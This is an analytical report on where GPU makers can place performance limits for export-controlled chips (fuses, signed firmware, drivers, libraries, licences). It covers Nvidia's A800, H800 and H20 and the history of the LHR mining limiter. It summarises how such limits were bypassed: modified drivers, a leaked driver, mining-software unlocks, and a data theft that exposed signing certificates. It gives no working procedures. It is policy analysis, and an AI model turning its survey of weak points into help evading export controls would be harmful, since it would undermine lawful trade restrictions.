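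The counter protects only cards that have received the update. As Petrie points out, a chip last updated before a flawed release can go on using that release indefinitely. Owners normally want security updates because the attacker is somebody else, but the owner of a limited card gains by not installing them. The maker can easily fix cards still in the warehouse by raising their counters before shipping, but it has to rely on owners to update the cards already sold.

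A maker can put some pressure on owners to update their firmware by making new software require it. One Nvidia data-centre driver does not start on certain Hopper GPUs whose firmware is older than a stated version, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)*. The notes list this as a known issue, not a security measure, but a maker could use the same dependency to enforce a repair. This would work on owners who need the new driver, such as gamers who want to play a new release. A company that runs the same trained model on the same software for two years may not need a new driver.

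If there is a mistake in the read-only memory where secure boot begins, the maker can correct it only by changing the chip, so cards already sold cannot be fixed.

### The kernel driver

The owner controls the operating system that runs the kernel driver, and no secret key protects the driver the way a signature protects the firmware. Nvidia publishes the source code of its Linux kernel modules with each release, under licences that allow anybody to change them. According to Nvidia's Linux driver documentation, Blackwell GPUs work only with these open modules. A limiter for a Blackwell card in the Linux kernel modules would therefore be public code that the owner could edit and rebuild. A careful maker would put it in the signed firmware or in the driver's closed parts.

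Nvidia's handling of communication between gaming cards shows how a driver lock fares in practice. In servers, GPUs that share a task run faster if each can read another's memory directly instead of passing data through the computer's main memory. An Nvidia employee confirmed that the RTX 4090 does not support this. Tom's Hardware reported that the RTX 6000 Ada, a professional card with the same silicon, does. The professional card cost $6,800 and the gaming card $1,599, so Nvidia has an obvious motive to keep the feature off the gaming card.

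Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) found in *Whack-a-Chip*, a Berkeley paper on export controls, that the lock on the RTX 4090 was in the driver. In June 2024 Tiny Corp., a small AI hardware company, published a modified driver that removed the lock, and anyone with an RTX 4090 could use it. The paper warns that such drivers could make data centres in China built from gaming cards more effective.

The RTX 5090 had the same kind of restriction, which did not last either. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model at Tsinghua University on up to 96 of these cards, using a modified version of Nvidia's open driver. They measured transfers between cards before and after the modification.

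| Transfers between RTX 5090 cards in one server | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| One direction (gigabytes a second) | 31.5 | 56 |
| Both directions together (gigabytes a second) | 32 | 111 |
| Delay (millionths of a second) | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Eight cards combining results (gigabytes a second) | 14.75 | 27.34 |
| Four cards on one processor combining results (gigabytes a second) | 16.33 | 46.31 |

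The new speeds between pairs of cards are close to the slot's limit of 64 gigabytes a second each way, which no driver can exceed. The change does not raise a card's TPP, so this lock provides indirect evidence about a limit on tensor cores, which a maker could place deeper than the driver. The same study contains a hint that some limits do sit deeper. Nvidia holds the RTX 5090's tensor cores to half their actual peak when they add up products in 32-bit numbers. Luo and colleagues were willing to modify drivers, but they still took the halved rate as the card's peak when they calculated how efficiently their training ran, and they do not report trying to lift the limit.

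Owners also go back to older, unmodified drivers for everyday reasons. In *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one owner reported that an older driver had fixed a fault, and another asked how to go back to it. If an official driver runs an export variant at full speed, by mistake or because it predates the limiter, owners can keep that driver, and Nvidia cannot delete their copies.

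The maker could refuse to support old versions, but a new driver must run on cards and firmware that customers bought years ago, and programs written for an old driver must run on the new one. According to Nvidia, its GPUs share a common driver architecture, and the same driver runs desktops and AI workloads in the cloud. Unless Nvidia makes a separate driver for China, the owner of a limited card therefore also receives the code for running an unlimited one. The driver must then recognise the limited card and treat it differently, while running on a machine that the owner controls.

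Other parties cannot easily see what the owner has done. An Nvidia GPU can sign a statement of its firmware and fuses, a process called attestation. This does not check the kernel driver directly, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*.

### The programming libraries

The libraries that programs call sit above the kernel driver. The main one is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. Nvidia does not publish the source code of CUDA's main components, so a lock there is harder to find than one in the open kernel modules, but the file containing it is still on the owner's disk.

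Luo and colleagues found a second restriction there. Nvidia's gaming cards block a server's network equipment from reaching GPU memory directly, which slows training across several servers. A small change to the closed library removed the restriction on the RTX 5090, and 24 cards in three servers then combined their results at 19.93 gigabytes a second, up from 8.87.

Hobbyists have broken other locks at this level. Nvidia reserved GPU virtualisation, which divides one card among several virtual computers, for professional cards. According to HotHardware's *How To Unlock NVIDIA Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*, the restriction on gaming cards was "entirely software based", and a program published in 2021 removed it. In August 2026 a modder patched a leaked library for DLSS 5, a new version of Nvidia's AI graphics feature, so that it ran on older RTX 40 cards, TweakTown reported. Nvidia used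 these locks to protect its product range, not to limit exports. A maker facing the loss of an export licence would presumably try harder to secure its locks, but buyers who want AI chips would also spend more than hobbyists do to break them.

A limit in a library is also weak because it restricts only the programs that use that library, and a developer can write another one that talks to the driver. Once somebody publishes such a library or a patch, it works on every card of that model. Nvidia can change the next release, but owners whose programs already work can keep using the old one.

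### Licence terms

The last option is to leave the card's speed alone and forbid certain uses in its licence. The owner has full control of the card, so the limit holds only if Nvidia can find a breach and make the owner stop. The ban can still affect businesses that advertise. Luo and colleagues found no widely available public rental market for the RTX 5090, which they attribute to Nvidia's licence terms, so they estimated an hourly price of $0.31 from the cost of their own machines and electricity. An H200 rented publicly for $4.00 an hour.

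The terms stopped them from publishing how they had modified the closed library, which slows the spread of the change, but not from modifying it or training on the cards. The terms don't slow the spread of changes to the Linux kernel modules, because Nvidia's licence for those allows anyone to edit and share them. Nvidia's ban on factory overclocking of the RTX 4090D worked in a similar way. The companies that build the cards had reason to obey because they depend on Nvidia for chips, but the ban didn't apply to their customers.

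### Limits that span two layers

A maker can split a limiter between layers, for example by using the driver to recognise AI work and the firmware to slow the card. The firmware's signature then protects only the firmware's half. If the firmware runs at full speed until the driver reports AI work, the owner can defeat the limit with a driver that never reports it, leaving the firmware unchanged. If the firmware stays slow until it has its own evidence that the work is a game, the owner has to fake that evidence, which is harder, but the maker risks slowing real games.

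The table compares the layers. The costs are a ranking based on the cases above, not prices.

| Where the limit sits | Who controls it after sale | Cost of defeat | Spread of a defeat | Repair by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units disabled by fuse | Nobody | Very high, and likely to destroy the chip. Overclocking can recover part of the loss cheaply | One card at a time | Rarely needed, but the maker cannot tighten the limit on sold cards |
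| Signed firmware with a one-way counter | The chipmaker, through its signing key | High: a flaw in a signed release or in secure boot, or a stolen key | Every card that accepts the flawed or forged file | Yes for new cards. Sold cards need the owner's cooperation, and a flaw in read-only memory needs a new chip |
| Signed firmware without a counter | The chipmaker, but the owner chooses among official versions | Low once any official version lacks the limit | Every card that can run that version | New releases do not stop owners from using the old one |
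| Kernel driver | The owner | Low to moderate: one skilled team, or an old version | Every card of the model, through a download | New releases only, which the owner can decline |
| Programming libraries | The owner | Low to moderate, somewhat higher where the code is closed | Every card of the model, for the programs concerned | New releases only, which the owner can decline |
| Licence terms | The owner | None technically, only the legal risk | Each owner decides | Legal action against owners whom the maker can find |

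## The data-centre versions: A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia seems to have placed the limits on its data-centre chips for China deeper than the driver. No public account describes anyone restoring full speed on the A800 or the H800, which Nvidia made to meet the 2022 rule. But DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained one of the strongest models of 2024 on H800s with the limit still in place.

The table compares the A800, the H800 and the later H20 with the original chips. Nvidia weakened each one mainly in the specifications that the export rule then in force measured. The chip-to-chip figures are totals for both directions.

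| Chip | Original | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | 64-bit operations a second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 400, down from 600 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| H800 | H100 | 400, down from 900 | unchanged | 0.8, down from 34 | unchanged |
| H20 | H100 | 900, unchanged | 296, down from 1,980 | 1, down from 34 | 4,000, up from 3,350 |

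### The A800 and "cannot be programmed"

In late August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that the Commerce Department had put the A100 under export control. By early November Chinese server sellers were advertising a replacement, the A800, as Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. Lenovo Press' product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, lists the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips, as the only difference between the two. A transfer rate below the 2022 rule's threshold was enough, so Nvidia did not have to reduce the chip's computing speed.

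Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* printed a fuller version of the statement, in which the company said the A800's hardware ensured this. The wording echoes "programmable to have" in the 2022 entry, which gave Nvidia a legal reason to stop customers from removing the limit. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment, so it is not public whether any official examined how the limit worked.

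Whether the statement is true depends on how Nvidia limits the bandwidth, which it has not described. Eight of the A100's twelve NVLink connections together carry 400 gigabytes a second. If Nvidia physically disconnected the other four, the statement is very likely true, because the remaining eight would each have to run at 1.5 times their design speed to reach 600 gigabytes a second, which is very unlikely.

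The statement is less reliable if the fuse only identifies the chip as an A800 and signed firmware then turns on eight connections instead of twelve. It would then hold only if the firmware's protection works and the chip also rejects the A100's firmware, which has a valid signature too.

The public evidence doesn't settle which mechanism Nvidia used. HotHardware guessed that it was a lock like the one Nvidia had put on gaming cards to deter cryptocurrency miners. Nvidia launched too quickly to have developed a new design, so it must have adapted an existing one, but that doesn't identify the mechanism.

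A later product offers weak evidence that the cut to the A800's link speed was permanent. In November 2023, after the US government had barred sales of the A800 to China, Nvidia's partners began selling a workstation card with the same GPU in North America, Europe and India, according to CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*. Its links still ran at 400 gigabytes a second, although no rule required that limit for US customers. Nvidia may instead have kept the limit to simplify its product line.

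### The H800's slower links and 64-bit arithmetic

The H800 was the Chinese version of the H100, the data-centre chip that followed the A100. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* lists two differences from the H100, slower NVLink and slower 64-bit arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), reports that NVLink was cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second in the server version, and attributes both reductions to regulatory compliance.

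These figures may count one direction or both, so comparisons need to use the same basis. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* gives the H800's link speed as 450 gigabytes a second, but that is what an unrestricted H100 can send in one direction, while the H800 can send 200.

The 64-bit figure of 0.8 trillion operations a second is for the H800 plug-in card, while the 34 in the table is for the H100's faster server module. The difference in format explains little of the fortyfold gap. The cut in 64-bit speed hardly matters for training neural networks. It also did not change the H800's status under 3A090, because the card's 16-bit speed alone gave it a score of about 12,100, well above the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia may have made the cut because of the separate 2022 restrictions on supercomputers.

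Slower links were therefore all that kept the H800 outside 3A090. As with the A800, Nvidia has not published how it enforced them.

### Why the absence of an unlock counts as evidence

A modified driver that anyone could download removed the lock on direct communication between RTX 4090 gaming cards. The A800 and H800 also had restricted communication between chips, and their owners were richer and more motivated, but no comparable release for them has come to light. This is evidence that not every limit on a chip is quickly removed. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia put the data-centre limit in fuses or signed firmware and the gaming limit in code that owners could edit.

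DeepSeek's conduct is better evidence than the silence. The company had over 2,000 H800s, engineers who wrote very low-level GPU code, and a great deal to gain from restoring the links. Yet it published measurements of the slow links and spent considerable effort working around them. If DeepSeek had found an unlock, it would have had good reasons to keep it quiet, but it would hardly have needed the workarounds.

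The absence of an unlock is still weaker evidence than a security analysis would be. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported on a researcher who had partly unlocked a different GPU with software. Some of its limits stayed in place, including one that the researcher suspected was controlled by fuses. The researcher described those limits as "no method found" rather than "proven unbreakable". The same caution applies to the A800 and H800, whose owners were mostly companies with little reason to risk expensive servers or publish what they learned.

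### How DeepSeek trained V3 with the limit intact

DeepSeek trained its V3 language model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the experts sit on different GPUs, so the chips must constantly send each token's data to the right experts and collect the results.

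That makes V3 a hard test of a chip with slow links. DeepSeek's engineers found that communication between servers would take about as long as computation, so a GPU that did one after the other would waste half its time. They reduced the problem in several ways:

- **Dividing the work differently.** Developers often split a single large multiplication among several GPUs, which then have to exchange results at once. DeepSeek avoided this method in training and put a good deal of effort into saving memory so that it could.
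- **Computing while data is in transit.** A scheduling method called DualPipe feeds batches through the chain of GPUs from both ends. Each GPU can work on one batch while it sends or receives data for another.
- **Changing which experts the model may choose.** V3 picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and these could be spread over eight servers. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four. The GPUs send the data once to each server over the network, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside.
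- **Using smaller numbers.** DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits and sent data to the experts in 8 bits, which halved that traffic compared with 16 bits. In smaller trial runs the change altered the training error by less than 0.25 per cent.

DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks, about 15 per cent, for moving data. The slow links explain only part of this, because several of these measures deal with the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed. An owner of H100s would have wanted some of them too. The H800's handicap was therefore smaller than the 56 per cent cut in link speed suggests, though no published comparison shows exactly how much faster the same run would have been on H100s.

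Pre-training, the main stage, took less than two months. The whole run used 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat the other openly available models of the time and was comparable to the leading closed ones.

No one is known to have removed the H800's limit, but DeepSeek found a workaround that was worth the effort, so the limit was not effective against that buyer. The workaround mostly required one-time engineering, and DeepSeek then released its communication code for others to use. A workaround can therefore spread as easily as a software unlock, even when the limit itself is permanent.

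DeepSeek's engineers were probably exceptional, and an ordinary company would probably have lost more, but export controls are meant to stop the most capable buyers in particular. A better argument for the controls is that they seem to have hurt DeepSeek more by limiting how many chips it had than by slowing each one. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

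The slow links mattered even less once V3 was in use, because DeepSeek sends the traffic between experts through the servers' network cards instead of NVLink when V3 answers users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a study of a rival Chinese system, reports that DeepSeek was running V3 and its successor R1 for users on H800 clusters. A group of 32 GPUs processed the prompts and a group of 144 generated the answers.

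### The October 2023 rule and the H20

In October 2023, more than a year before V3 appeared, the government cut off exports of the A800 and H800 to China by no longer using transfer rates to decide which chips to restrict. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that her department would update the rules "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily. Nvidia had to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for the following year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CRN cited. The rule did not remove the chips already in China, including those that DeepSeek was still using in 2025.

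Within weeks, Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, according to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 9 November 2023). Nvidia reversed the H800's approach in the H20. It cut arithmetic speed, which the new rule covered, by 85 per cent, and restored the full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second, which the rule no longer covered. The H20 also had more memory than the H100 and 19 per cent more memory bandwidth.

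The extra memory bandwidth helps explain why Patel and colleagues described one of the new chips as over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models, despite its much slower arithmetic. The H20 is still far behind the H100 at reading long prompts and at training, because both take a lot of arithmetic.

Part of the H20's limit is unusually hard to see from outside. Nvidia never disclosed how many cores the chip has, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reported 41 per cent fewer than in the H100. Disabling that many cores cannot explain an 85 per cent cut in TPP. If the number of tensor cores had fallen in the same proportion and nothing else had changed, the H20 would do about 1,170 trillion 8-bit operations a second and have a TPP of about 9,300. It actually does 296 trillion, and its TPP is just under the 2,400 threshold.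 Nvidia must therefore have reduced the work each remaining tensor core does to about a quarter of the H100's level.

Nvidia could have done this with fuses inside each tensor core or with firmware that makes the cores run more slowly. The difference matters to a regulator because a buyer who defeated a firmware limit could get up to four times the speed. The H20's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not depend on the tensor cores, fell by only a third. That probably explains why the chip was only 28 per cent slower than the H100 in the single synthetic test that Wccftech reported.

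Official documents do not help much. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer had found specifications only on unofficial sites and was told to contact Nvidia's sales team. An exporter who relies on a chipmaker's published TPP figure needs a document to cite, and for the H20 that apparently meant asking Nvidia.

### Raimondo's warning

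The H20's specifications were already public when Raimondo spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on 2 December 2023. She told chip executives that if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" in a way that still enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Martin (2023) reported in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* that she singled out Nvidia. She also complained that the bureau responsible for export controls had a budget of only $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets.

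Raimondo was warning that formal compliance would not protect a product that officials thought defeated the rule's purpose. In practice the government restricted the H20 only in April 2025, sixteen months after her speech and under a different president. It based the restriction on bandwidths that Nvidia had not reduced. According to Nvidia, the government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

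Chinese companies had at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, but early in 2025 they were reportedly ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models, according to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion, about a tenth of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. The company also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use.

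### Nvidia's case for selling compliant chips

Nvidia had a reasonable complaint about predictability. The government had published a numerical test, which encourages companies to build products that pass it. At the launch of the October 2023 rule, Raimondo said "we don't want to be more restrictive than necessary", which implies that the government had decided to allow chips below the thresholds. If officials also threaten to ban any chip designed to fit the thresholds, companies cannot tell from the rule what they may sell.

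Officials can answer that the thresholds only approximate what they care about, which is how much AI work a buyer can do with the chip. A designer who aims just below a threshold can preserve most of that ability, as Nvidia did with the H800. On this view, the warning was fair notice that the thresholds would change. Nvidia knew the risk when it built up billions of dollars of inventory of a chip that only just met the limits.

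Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Export Compliance Daily that lost sales in China would reduce the profits American firms spend on research. He also expected the controls to push China to develop its own chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly defended H20 sales in 2025 by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

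Nvidia went further and told Tom's Hardware that a ban on the H20 would bring "zero national security benefit" because China had ample chips of its own. This has some support on paper, since Huawei's Ascend 910B does 390 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H20 only 148. But the H20 has two and a half times the memory bandwidth, and Chinese cloud companies spent billions on it because it performed better in practice than domestic chips. Tom's Hardware put their outstanding orders in 2025 at around 700,000. They would not have ordered so many if domestic chips had worked as well for them, so a ban would have done them some harm. Nvidia's argument about predictability is stronger than its claim that a ban would achieve nothing.

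In July 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again, as Fortune (2025) reported. China's internet regulator then told large technology companies to pause their purchases while it investigated whether the chips contained tracking features or back doors. Nvidia denied that its chips had either. Such suspicions are an obstacle to any limit that requires the chipmaker to keep control of a chip after selling it, because the buyer must trust the maker not to use that control for anything else.

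## The mining limiter of 2021 and 2022: what happened when a driver had to recognise a workload

The limits on Nvidia's data-centre chips apply whatever program the chip is running. The best-documented case of a limit that depended on the program comes from cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021 Nvidia launched a gaming card that ran at about half speed when its driver recognised one kind of mining. Three months later it extended the limit, under the name Lite Hash Rate (LHR), to most of its new gaming cards. No export rule required this, so the case is not evidence about compliance. But owners tested their cards and posted the results, which show when the limit failed and how fast the cards then mined.

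### What the driver had to recognise

Until September 2022, Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, relied on miners to secure its records. A miner's computer combined a batch of transactions with a trial number and put them through a fixed calculation called a hash. If the output fell below a target, the miner earned coins; otherwise the computer tried another number. A card's hash rate is the number of trials it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

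The speed of Ethereum mining depended mostly on memory bandwidth. Each trial read 128 bytes from each of 64 unpredictable places in a table of more than four gigabytes, so it moved 8,192 bytes. The memory of the GeForce RTX 3060 can move 360 gigabytes a second, which allows at most 44 million trials a second, and reviewers measured about 42 million.

Ethereum mining was easy to tell from other work. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, pointed out that it is limited by memory bandwidth and consists almost entirely of random reads, unlike games and most other computing. A miner who changed the calculation to disguise it would have earned nothing, because other computers on the network checked each result against the same published formula.

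Nvidia's drivers detected "specific attributes" of the mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 per cent, according to its announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. 2Miners, a service for pooling mining work, found that an RTX 3060 mined at 42 MH/s for the first few seconds and then dropped to between 24 and 26 MH/s. The limiter evidently could not classify a program until it had been running for a short time.

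The detection seems to have been accurate at its narrow task. Smith had not seen it slow anything other than mining on the RTX 3060. It also detected Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, while some other currencies ran at full speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

Nvidia said the limiter was meant to get GeForce cards to gamers during a severe shortage. The company also had commercial reasons. It was launching a separate line for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), which had no display outputs and, according to Smith, sold at higher prices. Miners who bought CMPs instead of GeForce cards would not flood the second-hand market with gaming cards when mining stopped being profitable, as miners had in 2018.

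### The "secure handshake" and driver 470.05

Before the launch, Nvidia told journalists that the software "cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". It then said, in a longer answer printed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware stopped users from removing the limiter from the driver.

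Nvidia did not explain the handshake. The term usually means that components check each other's authenticity before working together, which would protect the card against an altered driver. It would not help if Nvidia released a genuine driver without the limit.

Nvidia released a driver that lifted the RTX 3060's mining limit less than three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February 2021. The driver, 470.05, was a test version for developers that also reached members of Microsoft's Windows Insider programme. The Japanese site PC Watch first reported full-speed mining and believed that it took a modified driver and modified firmware. The German site HardwareLuxx tried that combination and got 35 MH/s. Mui's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptomining Limiter Can Be Bypassed* reported that the site then restored the card's original firmware, kept Nvidia's driver and got over 41 MH/s. The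 same card had previously managed 21.7 MH/s. According to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021), the driver lifted the limit only on the main card in a computer, so a miner with several cards in one machine gained less.

Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* measured a rise in the card's Ethereum hash rate from just under 22 MH/s to just under 42, and to 50.2 with the memory overclocked. At 50.2 MH/s the card would earn about $5.35 a day after electricity and repay its $329 list price in 62 days. With the same electricity bill, a card held to 22 MH/s would take about five months. The limiter therefore slowed the payback but did not make mining unprofitable at that month's prices. Few buyers could find a card at list price during the shortage, which would have lengthened both periods.

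Nvidia admitted that driver 470.05 "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. By then other websites had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) pointed out that owners could install a copy and ignore every later update. The evidence supports the claim that the driver controlled whether the card was slowed, but not TechPowerUp's broader conclusion that the limiter was purely in the driver. The chip and firmware may well have checked that the driver was genuine, and 470.05 would have passed that check.

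### Nvidia's repair

Nvidia first restored the limit with driver 466.27, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported, but owners who had 470.05 did not have to install it. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060s enforced the limit more strongly, with revised firmware that required a minimum driver version and so kept out older drivers that lacked the limit. Later that month Nvidia did the same with new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which required driver 466.71 or later. That check might not have excluded 470.05, which has a higher number, but Nvidia reportedly also gave the new chips a different identifier, and a driver cannot run a chip it does not recognise.

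Nvidia did not change cards that customers already owned. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, an announcement on the company's blog, Wuebbling said that the reduced rate applied only to newly made cards sold with the LHR label. An RTX 3060 sold in the first weeks could keep using the leaked driver indefinitely.

NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* (2021) reported that over 80 per cent of the GeForce cards of that generation shipped in the quarter to 1 August were the new LHR cards.

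### Partial recovery in August 2021

In mid-August 2021, less than three months after the revised cards appeared, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised their speed from 50 per cent of the unlimited rate to between 68 and 70 per cent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (2021) reported that one owner's RTX 3060 Ti reached 40.5 MH/s, up from 30 under the limit. The unlimited card ran at about 60, according to RedShark News' *Crypto miners bypass Nvidia Lite Hash Rate limiters*.

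This time Nvidia had made no mistake with a driver, and the new firmware worked as intended. A free download nevertheless recovered some of the mining speed that the limiter had removed, leaving the card nearly a third below its full speed. Miners also found that they could use a card's full capacity by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time.

### The theft of February 2022

On 23 February 2022 Nvidia discovered that intruders had entered its network. It confirmed that they had taken employees' credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information", according to The Daily Swig's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* (2022). A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and told Nvidia to remove the mining limiter. The group then demanded that Nvidia publish the source code of all its GPU drivers, and threatened to release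 the company's chip designs if it refused.

The group said it had a terabyte of data, including everything about Falcon, a small processor in Nvidia's chips whose functions include security. It also offered to sell a bypass for the limiter. *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer*, in Tom's Hardware, called it odd that a group with a working bypass would ask Nvidia to remove the limit. Possibly, as several of the site's readers suggested, the thieves had the technical documents but not the skill to turn them into a working program. PC Gamer later wrote that some of the group had apparently been arrested before it could release a bypass.

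The leak also included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* (Endicott, 2022) reports that criminals began using them to make malware look like Nvidia's own software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept files signed with them. Microsoft could have revoked them, but that would have broken some genuine Nvidia drivers. A chipmaker would face a similar choice if somebody stole the key behind an export limiter, because revoking it would also stop older firmware that honest owners were still running. Endicott's account concerns the Windows certificates, not the separate keys that protect Nvidia's firmware.

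The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, found no sign that a state had backed Lapsus$. It counted eight to ten known members in April 2022, several of them juveniles, and noted that the attacks had not always needed advanced tools. The people who stole the documents on Nvidia's mining limiter wanted to please miners, or perhaps only to become famous. Documents on an export limiter would be worth far more to a foreign intelligence service.

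### Full speed in May 2022

On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining power, announced that it had completely unlocked LHR cards, in a post that The Cryptonomist (2022) reproduced. Testers at Benchmark.pl, a Polish site, got 117 MH/s from an RTX 3080 Ti that had earlier reached 85 to 88, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The earlier figure is about three-quarters of the later one, so it probably already included a partial recovery.

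The unlock worked only for Ethereum's algorithm and only on Windows, and some owners of RTX 3060 cards saw no improvement. According to Mann, in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. A rival mining company, Kryptex, announced a similar unlock almost immediately. Miners had to be careful about whose software they used, because criminals had been circulating malware disguised as LHR unlocks.

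NiceHash's first release did not unlock LHR v3, a third version of the limiter that Nvidia had built into two cards launched that year, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. Those cards lost most of their protection within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reported that a new version of NiceHash's program raised them from about half of their full mining speed to about 90 per cent. A reader commented that NBMiner had offered the same a week earlier. Guru3D's *NVIDIA LHR version 3 anti-crypto algorithm for RTX 3050/3080 12GB* dated the new version to the same month as the first unlock and said this suggested that LHR v3 had not been difficult to unlock.

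Nvidia itself removed the limit in autumn 2022. On 15 September Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and in October owners noticed that LHR cards mined at full speed with driver 522.25. PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on Ethereum Classic and found that its hash rate rose from 75 MH/s to over 103 MH/s. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the driver's release notes did not mention the change, and suggested that Nvidia wanted to clear old stock. PC Gamer doubted this because mining was no longer profitable.

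| Date | Card | What changed | Before (MH/s) | After (MH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | RTX 3060 | Nvidia's driver 470.05, released by mistake | 21.7 | over 41 |
| August 2021 | RTX 3060 Ti | NBMiner, partial recovery | 30 | 40.5 |
| May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | NiceHash, full unlock | 85 to 88 | 117 |
| May 2022 | RTX 3080 12GB (LHR v3) | NiceHash, about 90 per cent | about half speed | about 104 (NiceHash's estimate) |
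| October 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | Nvidia's driver 522.25, on Ethereum Classic | 75 | over 103 |

### How long the limiter lasted

The leaked 470.05 driver permanently removed the limit on the cards on sale at the time, but not on the revised cards, which outnumbered the originals within a few months. A single leak therefore matters most late in a product's life, when the maker has already sold most of the cards. For an export variant, the early cards matter as well, because buyers already have them.

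The revised limiter lasted a little over eleven months before NiceHash announced a full unlock, so driver and firmware together can delay a large and motivated group of users. Eleven months is an upper estimate, because a miner who had an unlock earlier had good reason to keep it private. The theft also makes the figure harder to interpret. NiceHash announced its unlock ten weeks after the theft and has not said how it developed it, though nobody has shown a connection. If the stolen files did help, the limiter might have lasted longer without the theft.

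Only the first revision of the limiter held out longer than the version before it, although people often say that each revision did. Even that was only because Nvidia itself had undone the original limiter within three weeks. LHR v3 lasted at most five months before miners recovered nine-tenths of the speed. People who had learned to defeat the second version were probably well prepared for the third. Miners never publicly recovered the last tenth, but with mining profits falling they had little reason to try hard.

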